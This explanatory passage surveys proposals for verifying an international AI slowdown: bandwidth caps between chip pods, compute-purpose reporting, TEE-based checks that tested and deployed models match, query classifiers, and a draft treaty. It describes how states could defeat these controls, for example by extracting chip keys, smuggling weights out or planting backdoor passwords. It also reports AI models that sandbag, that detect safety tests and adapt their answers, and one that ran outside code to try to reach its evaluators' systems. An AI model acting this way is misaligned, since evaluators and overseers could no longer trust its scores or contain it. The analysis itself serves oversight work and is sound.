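The cap would also slow permitted work. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so operators would need to open the connection at full speed periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. Scher and Thiergart leave the details to later work, but any opening long enough to load a model would also let pods exchange gradients. Allowing data only into the pod during these periods would help prevent this, since training also requires each pod to send its results out.

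Generating images, audio or video might exceed the cap. Operators could confine that work to certain pods under closer supervision. They would also need to block hidden wireless connections. A 5G phone's connection, at about 500 megabits per second, would carry nearly five times the data that low-bandwidth training needs. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

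### How long would the margin last?

If developers reduced the communication needed for training by another factor of 100, it would fall to 131 KB per second, almost exactly the cap, and the slowdown would disappear. The verifier could not respond by lowering the cap by a factor of 100, because text inference needs 85 KB per second.

Compressing the text would allow a lower cap. Scher and Thiergart think a token could probably take up less than one bit, which would reduce inference traffic to 5 KB per second or less. A cap at that level would slow the improved form of training about 26-fold, which is still considerable but only about a quarter of the slowdown they want.

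Scher and Thiergart take their assumed savings from experiments in 2023 and 2024, mostly on much smaller models. On a model with 150 million weights, one method performed about as well as standard training when the pods exchanged results every 500 steps. In a later test on a model with 1.1 billion weights, the pods exchanged results every 125 steps and the method did slightly worse than the baseline. Another group compressed gradients 117-fold, but did so while fine-tuning an existing model. Scher and Thiergart admit that multiplying these savings together is imprecise. The cap could therefore be stricter than necessary for a model of Llama's size, or newer methods could already have made it too loose.

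They also consider another form of training, in which each pod handles some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next pod. This sends less data than exchanging gradients, but even a model designed for the purpose could process only 12.5 tokens per second under the cap, or 1,250 if compression and other improvements made it 100 times faster. Llama's developers processed 2.6 million tokens per second in training, about 2,000 times the higher figure. The cap therefore leaves a wider margin against this method than against training that exchanges gradients efficiently.

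### When training consists largely of inference

A change in how developers train models could weaken the cap even if communication methods stopped improving. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the compute could eventually go to generating high-quality synthetic data, with only a small part used to adjust the weights. Generating the data is inference, so a pod could do it at full speed.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem. A model makes many attempts, known as rollouts, at a task, and developers adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts rollouts as internal inference.

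The cap slows a training run less when more of the run's compute is inference. If inference makes up a share *s* of the compute, and the cap makes only the rest take 100 times as long, the whole run takes *s* + 100(1 − *s*) times as long. The slowdown is about 50-fold when half of the compute is inference, 11-fold at 90 percent, and twofold at 99 percent.

The cap would hinder reinforcement learning in another way. The pods need updated weights as the model improves, and a full set could arrive only when the operator opened the connection. The cap would hinder synthetic data production less, because producing data with a finished model would not require these updates.

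Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in showing that monitored chips only run inference from permitted models, for example by repeating a sample of their computations. This could expose rollouts from a secret model, since its weights would not match an approved set, but it would not reveal whether someone later used a permitted model's output for training.

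Lui considers inference-only verification useful but advises against putting most technical and political effort into it. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue.

### Classifying compute by its purpose

Dean and Larsen would ask AI companies to report how much compute they use for each purpose. A company would log the chip time for every job, and details such as who started it and which data it used. Human reviewers and AI classifiers would then decide whether each job helped make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

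In an illustrative disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research and development on capabilities and 19 percent to serve customers. Rollouts that help train a stronger model would count as research and development, even though the chips are doing inference. Classifying compute by purpose avoids the weakness of the bandwidth cap, but the reviewers need far more access to judge a job's purpose than to measure a chip's traffic.

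Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be too large for a treaty that bans individual training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Six percent of 100,000 H100s is 6,000 chips. Those chips could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, roughly the speed achieved in training Llama.

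The same error matters less for a limit on the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities. In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a cap of 15 percent, so a company at the cap that hid another 6 percent would be using 21 percent. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself) by a year. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

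A company that filed a false disclosure could face legal penalties, but a government that meant to cheat could order its companies to lie. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend combining six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around all three until research makes substantial progress. The other three sources, whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff, could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

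## Checking model evaluations and monitoring deployed models

Chip monitoring can show how much computation went into a model, but not what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart think rival states could test each other's models to reassure each other that both are developing AI slowly. The inspector would have to test the model that the other state actually uses, and the score would have to reflect what that model can do. The test would also have to hide the developer's weights from the inspector, and hide the inspector's questions from the developer, who could otherwise prepare the model for them.

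### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A state with something to hide could submit a weaker model for testing. Scher and Thiergart's main defense is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides the data from outsiders. Nvidia sells this feature on its AI chips as Confidential Computing. The check would go as follows:

1. Both states approve the test code. The developer loads its model into the TEE and the inspector loads the questions, and neither can see what the other has loaded.
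2. The TEE calculates a hash of the weights and of the code that runs them. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same input and changes if even one weight changes. Nobody can work backwards from it to the weights.
3. The chip signs the hash with its private key, as it would in a location check.
4. The deployed model also runs in a TEE, which produces a signed hash in the same way. If the two hashes match, the inspector knows that the state is running the model it submitted.

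Inspectors could also link the deployed model to a declared training run by repeating part of the run and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with the model's hash.

Scher and Thiergart rate this method Medium and estimate that it will take 1–4 years. They considered it very close to ready in 2024. Developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release, which complicates the check because any adjustment to the weights changes the hash. They suggest keeping a tamper-proof record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. They also rate this record Medium and estimate that it will take 1–3 years.

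### What the hardware can withstand

In 2024 Nvidia's TEE worked on only one H100 at a time, which ruled out the largest models. The 810 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B, for example, need at least 11 H100s with 80 GB of memory each.

Newer hardware has removed this limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt the links between AI chips, so a protected model can run across several chips. A remote inspector can check signed reports from the AI chips and the central processor (CPU) that controls them.

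Physical attacks are still a problem, as they are for location checks. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of Nvidia's system, the system is not designed to stop attackers who open a chip's package to probe its connections or memory. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove properties of large models using TEEs, also does not cover physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping one AI chip for another. A government testing its own model on its own chips could try all of these. If it extracted the private key, it could sign the hash of the tested model while running a different one.

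The AI chip also relies on the CPU's TEE, which has weaknesses too. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites several published attacks on such TEEs, including one that uses malicious interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its work). Scher and Thiergart worry more that AI chips have not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security. They expect that secure evaluations could take several years to achieve if existing chips have flaws that nobody can repair.

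Until then, inspectors could watch the developer's own staff run the tests. To be sure they were seeing the right model, they would need access that might also reveal its secrets. For tests in which evaluators retrain a model or study its internal workings, a mutually trusted data center may work better than a TEE, because it is hard to specify all the approved code in advance. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that states could jointly build an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that would examine the model and report only the result.

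### Why a low score proves little

Even a perfectly secure test may underestimate a model's abilities or miss some of its dangers. Evaluators may lack the time, access or techniques to bring out everything a model can do, and someone may later discover a better technique. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, either because its developer trained it to or on its own. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart give a rating of Medium (1–5 years) to proving that a test has brought out a model's full ability, but add that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

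Most of these errors make a model look weaker or safer than it is, so a high score is better evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. But an agreement to move slowly would depend on low scores.

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect, though its suspicion doesn't prove that it changed its behavior. Evaluators could also watch a model's actions and written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

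Models also cheat on tests, which can inflate their scores. The AI Security Institute once made a cybersecurity test unsolvable by setting it up incorrectly, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development.

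### Knowing where every copy runs

An evaluation also can't show how a state uses its model afterwards. To check that nobody is using it to design weapons, for example, a verifier would have to know about every running copy and monitor each one. Scher and Thiergart favor keeping the weights in the data center where the developer trained the model, or in a few others, and watching them closely. They rate this Medium, at 1–5 years. Developers already have reasons to protect weights from thieves, but under a treaty the security measures would also need to stop the state that runs the data center from taking the weights out.

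One proposed safeguard is to limit outgoing data, since weights take up far more space than the text a model writes. At the speed Llama's developers reported, 100,000 H100s would produce about 13 MB of text per second. The operator could secretly send out Llama's weights over a connection of that capacity in about 17 hours. Scher and Thiergart cite research suggesting that weights could probably be compressed to about one bit each, which would reduce this to about an hour. They consider even 10 hours clearly too short, so the limit would have to be much tighter or inspectors would need other protections.

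The developer could instead encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could run them, but this again depends on private keys staying secret. Another idea is to keep one layer of the model in a monitored data center, so that nobody could run the model without it. A state might get around this by training a replacement for the missing layer. If a model could run on consumer hardware, Scher and Thiergart think controlling all such hardware would probably be infeasible.

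Once a verifier knows where the copies are, it can check what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose that each state write a classifier, a small program that reads everything going into and out of the other state's models and reports only "permitted" or "not permitted". An isolated multinational committee could examine the flagged exchanges. Scher and Thiergart rate this Medium, at 1–2 years, and think it would probably add less than 10 percent to the cost of running the models.

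The classifier could miss most prohibited queries and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many of them. If it had only a 1 percent chance of catching each one, it would catch at least one of 300 about 95 percent of the time. That assumes each query has an independent chance of being caught, but a state that found a wording the classifier always missed could use it every time. The verifier would also have to make sure that no query bypassed the classifier, which may require more secure chips.

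### Behavior rules and how a state could undo them

A state might use AI systems to research ways around an agreement. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that states agree on rules for developers to train into their models. One rule might be that models refuse to help violate a treaty, for instance by declining to work on training methods that would defeat the bandwidth cap. Developers already train models to follow written specifications, so this would add a rule to an existing process.

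Scher and Thiergart rate the idea Medium but estimate "1–100?" years. They think a large research effort could, within a few years, make current models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. For much more capable systems, getting a model to follow any rule reliably may be as hard as AI alignment as a whole. Treaties also change, so a model would have to accept real amendments and reject fake ones.

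A state that holds the model's weights could get around the rule without a jailbreak. During training, it could add a backdoor, such as a password that makes the model ignore the rule. It could also fine-tune the finished model, meaning train it further, until the rule no longer worked. Research on preventing this mostly considers attackers who use less than 1 percent of the original training compute, but a government might be willing to use more than 100 percent if it could hide the work.

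To detect such changes, inspectors would need to re-run parts of the training and then confirm that the training produced the deployed model. Scher and Thiergart still think the rules are worth pursuing, because adding them could require few resources.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart rate both High, at under one year. A whistleblower can reveal something that inspectors did not know to look for, such as an undeclared data center or a password hidden in a model. Interviews let inspectors choose the questions, including ones about things a power meter would not show, such as whether a company had trained a model to do badly on a test. Inspectors could ask several engineers separately and compare the answers.

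Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on people feeling safe enough to talk. Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and setting up reporting channels that would work even under intense state surveillance. They want interviews held in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. A government could still threaten an employee's relatives or coach staff before an interview. If nobody reports a violation, there may be none, or people may be too afraid to report it.

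### Requiring a safety case

In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart sketch how these methods could support a rule that every frontier project must follow an approved safety case. A developer would have to argue that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even though it could cause one. The developer could also rely on the judgment of trustworthy AI advisers. An international body would approve or reject the case.

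Inspectors would need to check different things depending on how the developer argued that its system was safe. If the developer said the system was too weak to be dangerous, inspectors would need authentic evaluations. If the argument relied on safeguards, they would need to know where the weights were and whether the classifiers were running. Re-running parts of the training would show whether the developer had followed its plan.

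A developer might have good commercial reasons to depart from the plan. For example, if the body had approved a system only for AI research, the developer would not be allowed to use it to run a pharmaceutical company, even if that would be very profitable.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody was developing frontier AI without a safety case. Chip monitoring could do much of this as long as frontier models need large amounts of compute. If they stopped needing it, the verifier would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how effective those would be. The safety case also has to be sound, because following a bad one would not prevent a catastrophe.

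### MIRI's example treaty

A year after the survey, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft sets its limits in compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Evaluations have a supporting role, helping the treaty's technical body track the progress of the medium-sized models the treaty still allows.

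The treaty adopts most of the survey's methods for monitoring chips. States would register their chips, move them into declared facilities within 120 days, and accept inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. The technical body could also re-run declared jobs, limit the bandwidth between chips, or use security features in the chips once those features were ready. If the body still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the state would have to switch them off.

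Groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s could stay outside the declared facilities. In the table, the times for the lowest and highest thresholds are Scher and colleagues' estimates for 16 H100s, and the time for the middle threshold follows from those estimates.

| Threshold | What the treaty requires above it | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site | 7.3 days |
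| 10²³ FLOP, for post-training | Ban | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 2 years |

The post-training limit also covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. Many of these models' weights are already public, so states can't prevent people from running them, but they can try to prevent large modifications. The limit has a weakness, since the table shows that someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach it in about ten weeks. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, described an earlier draft that set the threshold at 8 H100s, which would double the time. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to return to 8, but they expect smaller groups of chips to be harder to find.

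The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would make models more capable every year even under a fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on distributed training that could escape monitoring, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

To verify these restrictions, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that training runs above 10²² FLOP used only approved techniques, since an unfamiliar technique could be a sign of forbidden research.

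Scher nevertheless called verifying the research ban "pretty hard" and one of the plan's weak points. The draft may make it harder by allowing a researcher's home state to oversee the interviews. This oversight is meant to prevent misconduct, but it could discourage the honesty that Scher and Thiergart wanted to protect with neutral locations and privacy guarantees.

Keeping track of researchers would also miss research done by AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute substantially to creating superintelligence. Once models can, a state could use them to do forbidden research by running inference on chips the treaty allows it to use. Scher and colleagues write that governments would then have to control inference as well as training, and that verifying permitted use might become impossible.
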